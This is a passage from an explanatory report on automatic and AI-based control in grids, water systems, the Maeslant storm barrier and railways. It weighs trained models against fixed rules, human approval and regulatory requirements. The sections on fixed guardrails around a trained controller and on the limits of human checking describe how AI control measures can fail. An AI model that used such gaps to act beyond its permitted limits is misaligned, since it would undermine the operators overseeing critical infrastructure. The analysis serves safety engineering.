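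Staying connected has drawbacks for the owner. Savalia acknowledges that ride-through lets a disturbance reach further into a data centre, and that some existing sites cannot do it. Changing the design can take years. Waiting longer to disconnect also exposes equipment to more stress if the danger is real, so each device still needs a limit at which it disconnects.

Engineers can often find shared settings before they cause a large failure. After the California fire, the local utility and the grid operator looked for similar losses of solar power and found 11 between August 2016 and May 2017, some as small as 30 MW. The European panel wants operators to investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal operation, because a trip that has almost no effect then may reveal a setting that hundreds of other plants share.

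Planners can also assume the worst about devices whose settings they do not know. The Texas grid operator advises them to model data centres with unknown settings as disconnecting whenever the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and as staying off for the rest of the simulation. Owners have a reason to disclose their settings, because those who can show that a site performs better get a more favourable model.

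## What changes when the detector is a trained model?

After the 2016 fire in California, engineers traced most of the lost solar power to one setting, 57 hertz, and could then check other inverters for it. A trained model can detect events that a threshold would miss, but its errors may not be traceable to a single setting, and they are harder to predict, test for and explain.

### What is in use

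Grid operators already use trained models for forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes two tools that predict how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour. According to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026), ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections. The forecasting models don't switch any equipment themselves, but a bad forecast could leave staff with too little power in reserve.

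*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes how language-model agents at California's grid operator, CAISO, review requests to take equipment out of service and advise the people who make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, so this is not an independent account.

PJM has tested machine learning for load shedding. During a windstorm in 2022, with 16 transmission outages at once, PJM told a utility to disconnect customers to keep further failures from cascading. PJM's tools were designed for one failure and one overload at a time. A later paper proposed a method that calculates how much load to disconnect to relieve several overloads together, and uses machine learning to suggest which local lines to switch off. The tests succeeded, but *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*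 (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that an operator would still have to verify each plan.

No trained model appears to have been publicly confirmed to open a breaker, close a valve or stop a train on a working network without a person's approval. In a popular summary of its research, the American research organisation RAND says that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, but it names no operator or system. "AI" here could include the restoration software described earlier, which need not involve a trained model. RAND also describes software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, but this software continuously controls a customer's equipment rather than responding to an event on the network. Less has been published about water and transport than about power, so an unpublicised case could exist there.

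Even a forecast can lead to an automatic action. If operators arm a remedial action scheme because a model predicts heavy flow, the scheme will act automatically when a line opens. If the model's prediction is too low, the scheme may stay unarmed and do nothing.

### What learning can add

Suppose clean water at the river intake has an average conductivity of 560 microsiemens per centimetre in dry weather and 440 after heavy rain dilutes it, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. A fixed limit has to be well above 560, perhaps 620, or ordinary dry-weather readings will trigger it. If a discharge after rain raises the average from 440 to 480, the readings will almost never reach the limit.

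A model that has learned how rain affects conductivity predicts 440, so the discharge appears as a shift of two standard deviations. With one reading a second and a threshold that allows one false trigger a month, the cumulative-sum test detects a shift of that size in about seven seconds.

An engineer could write this rule by hand, because it adds only one variable. A trained model is more useful when the normal reading depends on rainfall, season, upstream pumping and many other things that affect one another.

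A fallen power line is harder to detect because a wire lying on dry ground may draw less current than ordinary customers do, so no current limit can separate the two. But the arc at the ground distorts the current irregularly, and a model may be able to learn that pattern. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by protection engineers, lists this as an emerging use for neural networks, models that combine many simple calculations using weights set by training. It also lists the early detection of slow voltage instability.

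Written rules can also miss errors for a long time. ERCOT uses them to find electricity prices distorted by bad input data, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. It is developing a tool that combines statistical tests with trained models, and says early results show faster diagnosis. But staff have time to investigate a suspicious price, so the tool does not need to be as reliable as a system that opens breakers.

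To respond automatically, a system must also identify what kind of event has occurred. PJM applied anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour, to the load at points across its grid. The team could see anomalies appear as a storm crossed an area, but Walter and colleagues report that this gave staff no guidance on how to respond, and PJM ended the project. A detector trained only on normal water flow can trigger on a burst main, a public holiday or a broken meter, but only the burst calls for closing a valve. A model needs examples of each to tell them apart.

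### Too few real events

PJM had too few examples when it tried to automate part of its review of requests to take equipment out of service. Staff read these requests partly to find the few that involve switching on new equipment. Researchers tested several models on this task, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the best balance between false positives and false negatives. But different companies' requests needed different preparation before the model could use them, and PJM decided to keep relying on human judgement.

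Overall accuracy is misleading for such a task. If one request in 200 involves new equipment, a model that always outputs "no" is right 99.5% of the time but misses every request that involves new equipment.

The shortage affects testing as well as training. Suppose a water utility has records of ten serious contaminations. If it trains a model on seven and the model detects the other three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. An engineer who writes a rule from chemistry alone can test it on all ten, and if the rule detects them all, that limit falls to 26% (author's calculations).

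Simulated events can make up for a lack of real ones, as in the EPA's contamination tests. But if every simulated contamination starts abruptly, the model may learn to detect abrupt starts and miss a real contamination that builds up over an hour.

### When the network changes

Model drift is a trained model's loss of accuracy when conditions change. During the pandemic restrictions of spring 2020, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average. If a model's errors had a standard deviation of 3% before the restrictions, a healthy grid would have looked like an anomaly of about 3.5 standard deviations, day after day (author's calculation).

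A sudden change like this is at least easy to notice. Walter and colleagues point out that when accuracy declines gradually, it is hard to tell when to switch to a backup or retrain the model. ERCOT expects to keep adjusting its models because the grid is changing, sometimes very quickly.

Frequent retraining can make a detector miss a slow change. Suppose a leak adds 1% to a district's night-time flow each month, and the utility retrains its detector every month on the previous month's data. The detector only compares the flow with a level 1% lower, and that difference is too small to trigger it. After a year the flow is almost 13% higher, and the detector still classifies it as normal. A fixed limit 10% above the original flow would have triggered in the tenth month (author's calculation). A utility that retrains often should therefore also keep an old reference level.

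Evaluating and maintaining a trained model takes staff time. PJM trained an XGBoost model to forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids. The model performed very well for some connections, but PJM ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it. An automatic detector that nobody maintains is more dangerous than a forecasting model that nobody maintains, because the detector can keep acting after it has become unreliable.

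### Confidence and accuracy

Many trained models give a probability with each answer. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the triggers to which it gives a 90% probability turn out to be real.

Rare events make calibration difficult. To give a model enough examples, developers often train it on data in which events are much more common than in real life. Suppose half of the training examples are contaminations, and the model correctly learns that a certain pattern of readings means a 99% probability of contamination. In the training data, that pattern is 99 times as likely to come from contaminated water as from clean water. If only one check in 1,000 on the real network involves contaminated water, the odds become 99 to 999, and the true probability is about 9% (author's calculation).

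Engineers can correct for this if they know the base rate. But to check the correction, they need many triggers with known outcomes, and a utility with two real events a year will take a long time to collect them.

If the model is poorly calibrated, the earlier rule for choosing between acting at once and asking a person can lead to the wrong choice. With the original example values, the system should act at once if the event has more than a 54% chance of being real. If the model assigns a 90% chance but only 40% of such triggers are real, the system will act when it should ask. The average loss per trigger is then 6 instead of about 4 (author's calculation).

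The problem is worst under unfamiliar conditions. A model trained to choose between "fault" and "heavy load" has to divide its confidence between those two, even if the readings come from a failed sensor. RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data do not represent well.

### One model at many sites

Developers are now building grid foundation models, which they train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a federal project to move such models from proof of concept to practical use. GridFM, a non-profit community that promotes open-source grid foundation models, includes more than 200 organisations, according to the laboratory's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*.

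If many utilities adapt their detectors from one model, those detectors may share a weakness, much as the Virginia data centres shared a rule for counting voltage dips. The weakness might appear only under a particular combination of readings, so engineers could not find it by comparing settings. Voting between two copies of the model would not help, because both would make the same mistake.

Sharing a model also helps utilities by pooling their training data. A utility with one serious event every five years has almost nothing to train on, but 200 such utilities together have 40 events a year (author's calculation). When one utility finds an error, the developer can correct the model for all of them.

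The advantage probably outweighs the risk when the tool only advises operators. A shared error would give many operators the same bad suggestion, and some of them might notice it. If the detectors act on their own, one disturbance could trigger all of them before anyone has looked at it.

### Explaining a trigger

Engineers investigating a false trip need to know why the system acted. Many trained detectors always give the same output for the same input, so an engineer who has kept the readings and that version of the model can reproduce the trigger exactly. It is harder to turn thousands or millions of learned weights into a reason that a person can check. Walter and colleagues also say the outputs of trained models can be difficult or impossible to explain, but the reason they give, that no discrete code produces a deterministic output, is not quite right because many of these models are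 deterministic.

ERCOT reviews several techniques for explaining a model's decisions. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. For example, it might show that the intake valve would have stayed open if conductivity had been 505 instead of 520.

A counterfactual explanation shows an engineer which readings the model relied on, but not whether the river was polluted. It also covers only one decision, whereas an engineer can work out from a distance relay's settings how it will respond to any combination of voltage and current.

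### A misleading score on water-treatment data

Researchers often test detectors on recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days that include attacks, some of which falsify sensor readings. A typical model learns from the normal days to predict the next readings, and triggers when the actual readings differ too much from its prediction.

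Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack readings that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Before scoring a model, many studies apply "point adjustment", which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the model flags even one of them.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings, one per second, and includes one attack lasting 100 seconds. A poor detector flags ten readings. Nine are false, and the tenth comes 90 seconds into the attack. The scores are (author's calculations):

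| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack readings counted as detected | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False flags | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 2% | 96% |

A detector that flags ten readings at random has about a 65% chance of flagging at least one during the attack, which would give it an adjusted score of 96% or more (author's calculation). A high adjusted score is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything.

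Point adjustment has a sensible motive. An operator needs only one alarm to learn of an attack, so penalising a detector for not flagging the rest of it would be unfair. But if an attack spans 100 readings, the method counts one correct flag as 100, while it counts each false flag only once. It also ignores delay, so a flag in the last second of an attack earns as much credit as one in the first.

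A utility would learn more from separate figures for the share of attacks detected, the delay and the number of false triggers per day. The detector in the example caught the only attack after a 90-second delay, and at that rate would trigger falsely more than 800 times in a normal day (author's calculation). It would therefore be unsuitable for controlling a valve automatically.

### Learning when to disconnect customers

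Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, by scoring the results of its actions. To teach it emergency load shedding, engineers can simulate thousands of faults and let it decide, several times a second, how much load to disconnect and where. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has a project of this type called High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control. ERCOT lists voltage control and restoration after blackouts among the possible uses of reinforcement learning, but does not list either among its own current uses.

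The controller's behaviour depends on how engineers set the score. Suppose it loses 50 points for each second of dangerously low voltage and one point for each megawatt it disconnects. If disconnecting 100 megawatts ends the low voltage three seconds sooner, the controller loses 100 points but avoids losing 150, so it learns to disconnect. If it loses only 30 points for each second, disconnecting avoids a loss of 90 points, so it learns to wait (author's calculation). The engineers have to decide how much an outage matters compared with the danger to the grid, as they do when they set a fixed rule.

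A trained controller does most of its calculation during training, so in an emergency it only has to turn the latest readings into an action. Software that optimises each plan during the emergency must search through alternatives as the voltage falls. A fixed scheme is just as fast as a trained controller, but it disconnects a preset amount of load even when less would be enough. A good test should therefore compare a trained controller with both on speed and on the amount of load disconnected.

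The test should also include emergencies unlike those in training. A controller trained only on ordinary shortages of generation would probably learn to disconnect customers whenever the frequency fell, but in the Spanish blackout this load shedding could have made the high voltage worse. Engineers could discover the problem by leaving all high-voltage emergencies out of the training data and then testing the controller on them. If they left out only a random selection of faults, the training data would still include every type of emergency in the test.

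### Language-model agents

CAISO's agents show how much work a language model can do without controlling equipment. CAISO's reliability coordination area, which covers much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or transmission equipment out of service. Staff spend about 40 hours reviewing the requests for each day of outages. According to Khuhro, the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, or less than a second per request. They compare requests with past ones and flag anomalies for the reviewers.

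Khuhro gives no error rate. When an audience member asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparing its output with that of established methods and keeping people involved. That works only if reviewers also check some requests the agents did not flag.

Other systems are at an earlier stage, or less has been published about their performance. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by a US national laboratory, describes eGridGPT, which combines language models with simulations to help operators interpret data, including up to 1,000 alarms an hour. Argonne National Laboratory reports that its GridMind agents consistently produced correct results with different underlying language models. Agreement between models is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because models trained on similar text can share the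 same errors.

Language models also fail in ways that a relay does not. At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of PNNL said the models can invent types of data and fail to follow instructions, for example by answering in the wrong query language. In his laboratory's design, the agent passes its recommendation to conventional software that calculates power flows and checks for overloads. This check can catch a plan that would overload a line, but only if the software has current data about the network. The laboratory warns that stale data can lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

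In an RTO Insider column, Knuckey warns of "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism". Developers can make a language model's output much more repeatable, but that addresses only part of the problem, because the model would also repeat its mistakes.

Agents would also be too slow for the fastest events. PNNL (2026) says data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds, and one of its researchers, Todd Hay, argues that people need automated tools because they cannot work at that speed. Yet the tools he describes would inform a person's decision, which no one could make that quickly. A language model typically takes seconds to answer. It could help choose which lines to shut off ahead of a wildfire, one of the tasks that PNNL and Amazon plan to study, but the immediate response to a sudden change in demand would need something much faster.

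### When more operators use AI

A trained system can also affect operators who do not use one. In a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a grid in which only some operators had AI.

The simulation is a game in which some companies choose how much power to generate and others choose how much to supply to customers. Their shared welfare is measured as the total benefit of consumption, minus the cost of generation and a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. At each step the program picks one company at random and lets it change its choice, unless a communication failure has cut it off. Companies usually choose the option with the highest payoff, but sometimes choose a worse one.

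The researchers tested four possible advantages of AI, one at a time:

- considering every possible option, while other operators could make only small changes from their current choice
- getting more turns
- being half as likely to lose communication
- choosing the best-paying option more reliably

The number of companies of each type that used AI ranged from one to about a dozen, and each setting ran 50 times for 1,000 steps.

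Only the first advantage caused the decline. With a few AI users of each type, welfare rose quickly and stayed close to its maximum (the paper gives the number as three in one place and six in another). With more, a growing share of runs fell towards a much worse equilibrium. The approximate welfare values, where higher is better, were:

| Outcome | Welfare |
|---|---|
| One AI user of each type | −15,000 |
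| A few AI users of each type | −16,000 |
| AI users limited to small changes | −970,000 |
| The worse equilibrium | −4,500,000 |

Tapia and colleagues attribute the fall to the size of the mistakes. An operator limited to small changes can make only a small error, which the next operator can usually correct. An operator with every option open occasionally makes a huge error, and the next operator may be unable to make up for it or may make another mistake. In the researchers' version of the original model, no run that settled into the worse equilibrium recovered.

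In the model, operators without AI had fewer options. RAND's popular summary gives a different reason, that they struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model doesn't include such confusion.

The result therefore depends more on how far an operator can move in one step than on AI. In the original model, which had no AI, every operator could consider every option, and many runs also fell into the worse equilibrium. The AI users in the first test were no better than anyone else at avoiding bad choices, because the researchers tested that advantage separately.

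An AI that had a wide choice of actions and also picked the best one very reliably might rarely cause the fall. In the model's formula, the odds of choosing a worse option over a better one are exp(−T × difference in payoff), where T measures how reliably an operator picks the best option. With a payoff difference of 5, the operator picks the worse of two options about seven times in 1,000 turns if T = 1, and about once in 22,000 if T = 2 (author's calculation).

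The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the model they adapted. The simulation has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. It cannot predict how many AI users a real grid could safely have, but it illustrates a trade-off. Restricting the AI users to small changes prevented the collapse but left welfare far below what the grid reached with only a few unrestricted AI users.

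### Putting fixed limits around a trained controller

Engineers can put fixed rules between a trained controller and the equipment. The model requests an action, and a simple program carries it out only if the request meets every rule. At the river intake, the rules might be:

- close the valve no faster than 40 seconds
- close it only if the town has at least 12 hours of treated water in storage
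- close it no more than once a day
- let only a person reopen it

However badly the model performs, its commands cannot burst the pipe through water hammer, and staff have about 12 hours to correct a false closure before the town runs short of water. Engineers can test these four rules thoroughly without understanding the model.

The four rules don't test whether a permitted closure is necessary, so a model could close the valve on clean water every morning and still satisfy them all.

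They also do nothing when the model misses a contamination, because the model then sends no request. A separate fixed threshold that can close the valve on its own would catch some of these contaminations. As with one-out-of-two voting, it would also cause more false closures. If the model and the threshold share a sensor that is stuck on a normal reading, both would miss the contamination.

Limits can also be wrong or too strict. An error in the fixed program apparently caused the sudden release at Cleveland Dam. A correct limit can block the right action in an emergency its designers did not foresee, such as a second contamination on the same day.

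Utilities do not yet have a standard method for judging whether such safeguards are adequate. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, is developing one with more than 25 organisations. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the method will cover failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, and include an open-source risk assessment toolkit.

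A safeguard at one site also cannot control the combined effect of many sites. In the earlier example of 60 data centres, every site could stay within a 30-megawatt limit on disconnection and the grid could still lose 1,500 megawatts at once. A grid operator would have to coordinate the limits, because no single owner can see what the others are about to do.

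## Does a human check catch the errors, and do the rules require one?

Fixed limits can stop a trained controller from closing a valve too fast, but not from closing it slowly when the water is clean. A person who approves each closure could prevent that mistake, given enough time and some evidence that the controller lacks. In many networks, operators would have neither. In the Netherlands, engineers let a computer decide when to close the Maeslant storm surge barrier because they considered people too unreliable. Official guidance on AI still favours a human check, but the guidance is voluntary.

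### What a checker needs

The American agency CISA and eight partner agencies in the United States and abroad make the case for a human check in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They argue that operators know the context, can notice errors in a model's output and stay in practice for emergencies.

How many errors operators can catch depends on what they can see. Suppose half of the false triggers at the river intake come from a drifting sensor, and the operator's only information about the river is that sensor's reading. Even an operator who judges everything else perfectly can stop at most half of the false closures. A second instrument or a water sample would raise that limit. A utility may therefore gain little from adding an approval button if it doesn't also give operators more evidence.

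The agencies also list risks of relying on people. Staff who depend on AI may miss whatever it misses, and may lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. False alarms distract operators and give them more to keep in mind, which can lead to further mistakes. At 1,000 alarms an hour, the peak mentioned earlier for grid control rooms, an operator has an average of 3.6 seconds for each (author's calculation).

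Approval can also become a habit, and an operator's overall accuracy will not reveal it. If a system proposes 1,000 actions and ten are wrong, an operator who approves everything without looking is right 990 times. A careful colleague who stops eight of the ten wrong actions but also rejects 2% of the good ones, about 20, is right only 978 times and so ranks lower on accuracy (author's calculation).

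The manager might be right if rejecting 20 needed actions does more harm than stopping eight wrong ones prevents. But the utility cannot compare the two until it knows how many wrong actions each operator would stop. The practical way to find out is to insert wrong proposals in a simulator and count how many each operator rejects.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic case against relying on a human monitor in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator then mainly watches for rare failures, and people are bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. When a failure comes, the operator has to take over with skills that have faded from lack of use.

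Bainbridge's argument applies directly to operators who approve a computer's decisions. If engineers use a computer because it processes more information, faster, than a person can, then the operator cannot check in real time whether its decision is correct. The operator can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

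Experiments give some support for keeping an operator involved. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues as finding that automation errors have the worst consequences at the highest levels of automation. A designer also needs to know how often automation fails and how much is lost to the human step the rest of the time. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 50 units under full automation and 20 with an operator involved, and happens once in 1,000 actions either way. If the operator's delay causes a loss of 0.1 units per action, full automation still has the lower average loss, at 0.05 units per action against 0.12 (author's calculation).

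In their own test at PNNL, Wenskovitch and colleagues gave a participant a neural network that recommends how to keep the grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. They timed each response and scored how much the participant changed the grid and how far it remained outside its limits. A chest strap recorded heart-rate variability, which falls as mental effort rises, and questionnaires covered workload and trust.

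An operator may follow bad advice out of too much trust or reject good advice out of too little. The pilot had only one participant, so it tested the method and cannot establish how often operators do either. A study would need about 200 wrong recommendations in each of two conditions to have a good chance of telling an 80% catch rate from a 90% one (author's calculation), and few utilities could spare their operators for long enough to collect that many.

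### A barrier that closes itself

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from North Sea storm surges. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres long, normally rest in docks on either side of a shipping channel. To close the barrier, machinery pushes the gates into the channel, where they fill with water and sink onto the bed. According to Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, a computer system called BOS starts this process by itself, using fixed logic. It does so when the predicted water level reaches 3 metres above the Dutch reference level in Rotterdam and 2.9 metres in Dordrecht.

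Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, explain why. Two of them worked for the company that built BOS. They put the chance that a person fails at a complex task, such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it, at one in 1,000. The requirements for BOS were stricter:

| Failure | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| BOS does not close the barrier when it should | 1 in 10,000 |
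| BOS does not open the barrier when asked | 1 in 100,000 |

The limit for opening is tighter because river water can build up behind closed gates and destroy the barrier. A needless closure could also flood the land with trapped river water, and Chaudron and colleagues estimated that the restrictions on shipping would cost millions of guilders.

The comparison between person and computer is weaker than it looks. One in 1,000 is a general figure for human error, and nobody had measured the rate for this barrier's operators. One in 10,000 was a target for software that had just entered service. The developers used mathematical specifications to find mistakes early, but they did not fully prove any line of the program correct.

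The case for the computer also depends on how reliable the whole barrier has to be. *Failure Analysis of the Hydraulic Drive System in a Storm Surge Barrier* (2001) gives the original requirement as one failure in 1,000 operations for the complete barrier. A person who failed once in 1,000 operations would have accounted for all the permitted failures before any pump or motor broke down. Waasdorp gives today's legal limit as one failure to close in 100. If the two limits cover the same failures, the same person would now account for only a tenth of those permitted (author's calculation).

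### People as the backup

People still affect how reliably the barrier works. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, estimates its chance of failure with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of many small failures. *Maeslant Barrier* (Walraven, 2019), a presentation by one of the agency's engineers, reports about 9,000 basic events in the tree, including human errors. The tree also accounts for people's ability to correct failures.

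The credit given for staff intervention can decide whether the barrier meets the legal limit. Suppose the automatic closure fails once in 20 attempts and staff correct nine out of ten of those failures. The barrier then fails once in 200 attempts, which is within the limit. If staff correct only half, it fails once in 40, which exceeds the limit (author's calculation, with invented rates).

Waasdorp examined what the official analysis leaves out and quantified three topics, including the unverified reliability of these human interventions. He found that the omissions could raise the estimated chance of failure tenfold or lower it by up to half. For a barrier exactly at the legal limit, the chance would be between one in 200 and one in ten (author's calculation). This range is uncertain because it rests partly on expert judgement. In its own statutory assessment in 2022, Rijkswaterstaat found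 that outsiders could not verify the official analysis because it was not transparent about its assumptions and data.

Real closures have added little evidence so far. During storm Pia on 21 December 2023, the barrier closed automatically at its normal closing level for the first time since it opened in 1997, according to Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024) in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, Rijkswaterstaat's report on the storm. That morning, forecasters predicted that the water at Rotterdam would reach 300 centimetres, the closing level, if the barrier stayed open. The sea outside then rose 3 centimetres higher than forecast, so the closure was probably needed, though only by a small margin. The water in Rotterdam peaked at 244 centimetres behind the closed gates.

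One success cannot show that the failure rate is as low as one in 100. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 299 successes in a row, or nearly 7,800 years at one every 26 years (author's calculation). According to *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, by Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, earlier closures were tests or happened because operators stepped in. They provide some evidence about the gates, but much less about the computer's decision in a storm.

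Bainbridge's point about practice applies strongly here. Walraven warns that the necessary expertise is scarce and that people can often gain it only by operating the barrier. In 26 years, the staff who may have to step in if a closure fails have had only one automatic closure in a real storm to learn from. Rijkswaterstaat is studying whether a simulator could help.

### Checking the program instead of the action

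People can also check a system long before it acts. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check of the software that floats and sinks the barrier's gates. The researchers translated the software's design, 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a mathematical model and tested 40 statements about its behaviour. One was that the process of opening a dock door ends only when at least two switches register the door as open.

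Of the 40 statements, 36 held immediately. Most of the others held after the researchers refined the model or the wording, and one was fundamentally incorrect. The work also exposed a design fault. When some pumps malfunction, the software can run more pumps at once than the electricity supply allows. An operator approving a closure from a screen would have had no reason to suspect this.

Other researchers had earlier found discrepancies between the program and its specification in the part of BOS that decides whether the water level is too high. If these had led to a bad decision, an operator who had to approve it might have caught the error by checking the water levels separately.

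The mathematical check also has gaps. Beers and colleagues used a limited set of water levels and left out some combinations of failing pumps and valves. The check also cannot show that a sensor is broken or that a technician has overtightened the bolts, a human error that Walraven's presentation mentions as hard to model. Rijkswaterstaat plans to replace the control software, so engineers can correct the faults before the new version moves a gate.

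### An hour and a half at Lancaster

People can stop trains over a false alarm even when no automatic detector is involved. On the evening of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England, and a photograph that appeared to show serious damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was undamaged, and the stoppage affected 32 passenger and freight services.

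People decided to stop the trains, whether or not an AI tool produced the photograph. AI is suspected, but CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the photograph's precise origin is unverified. An AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless lists the case as one in which AI directly led to the disruption (OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025)).

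Their decision may still have been reasonable. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, told Parliament that Network Rail treats such an image like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public. Staff caution or stop trains, then compare the report with drivers' accounts, CCTV and structural monitoring while an inspection team travels to the site (Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025)). This resembles an automatic response with a sensitive setting. If a stoppage costs £100,000 and a train on a broken bridge would cost £100 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of real damage is above one in 1,000 (author's calculation, with invented costs).

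The human check caught the error, but only after the railway had stopped trains. Lord Hendy did not explain why the check took so long. Faster confirmation would matter more if such pictures became common. If one report in ten were real, a rule of stopping trains before checking might cause nine needless stoppages for each damaged bridge. If only one in 1,000 were real, the rule would cause 999, and staff might start to dismiss reports, including the real one.

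### What the rules ask for

CISA and its partners advise owners of operational technology (OT) to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". The guidance does not forbid such control, and owners can ignore it without breaking any rule. It focuses on machine learning and language models. The agencies say owners may also apply it to older automation, but nobody could apply it literally to a protection relay.

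The agencies' advice depends on what the AI does. If it only recommends maintenance, for example, engineers can put each recommendation through their existing procedure for changes. If it controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies therefore want a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. They also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise against using language models for safety decisions.

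They also ask owners to compare a model's false positives with the base rate of true ones. If an operator had to approve each action in the earlier base-rate example, only about one request in 27 would be justified (author's calculation), and the easiest habit would be to reject them all.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in a way that suits the risk and the system's autonomy. EU legislators have postponed this duty to 2 December 2027.

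Under the Act, oversight means that the people in charge should be able to override or stop the system where appropriate, but they need not approve every action. With a fast breaker, that power would help only after the breaker had tripped wrongly. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which probably excludes most of the relays and controllers that act automatically today.

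Dutch law sets a maximum chance that the Maeslant barrier fails to close, and Rijkswaterstaat can meet that limit with a computer, with people or with both. NERC's limits on the damage from a false operation work in a similar way. A rule that regulates the result still works when an event is too fast for a person to respond, but someone has to be able to verify the numbers, which has proved difficult for the Maeslant barrier.

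### When there is no time to ask

Whether a person can approve each action depends first on how long the action stays useful:

| Event | Time available | Can a person approve each action? | What people can decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A branch touches a Californian power line | About a tenth of a second | No | Which lines use fast-trip settings that day |
| An earthquake approaches BART's tracks | From none to about 50 seconds | Only with a long warning | The shaking level at which trains slow |
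| Voltage rises in Spain, April 2025 | 57 seconds to the first large trip | Barely | The voltage at which each reactor connects |
| Polluted water enters the river intake | About half an hour | Yes | How fast the valve closes and how much stored water it needs |
| A storm surge approaches Rotterdam | Several hours | Yes | The water level at which the barrier closes |

The bottom row is unusual because Dutch engineers left people out of the decision even though there was time to ask them. Feeder switching also allows time for an operator's approval, which adds only a few minutes. In the top row, a law requiring approval would either make the response useless or turn the approval into a formality, such as a button that staff press at the start of each shift.

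For fast events, the realistic alternative is to approve the response in advance. Engineers then have days to examine and test the condition, the action and its limits, and they can consult other specialists. Examples include PG&E's daily decision about where to switch on its settings and the arming of remedial action schemes.

The main drawback of approving one setting instead of each action is that a single mistake can affect every action. Suppose a person approves 1,000 actions individually and gets 2% of them wrong, making about 20 errors scattered over time. If engineers instead approve one setting that controls all 1,000 actions, and that setting has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance of 1,000. The average is 20 in both cases (author's calculation).

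An operator's lapses will keep occurring, but engineers can correct a bad setting once they find it. If they find it after ten errors, the average falls from 20 to 0.2 (author's calculation). This works only if the errors happen one at a time. The 57-hertz setting in California's solar farms and the dip counters in Virginia's data centres acted at many sites at once, before anybody could learn from the first mistake. Introducing a new setting at a few sites first would give engineers some chance to find a mistake before it affects the rest.

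### When nobody answers

For slower events, designers must also decide what happens if the operator does not respond. A controller can wait for approval, or it can announce the action and go ahead unless someone objects. The river intake leaves enough time for a ten-minute objection period.

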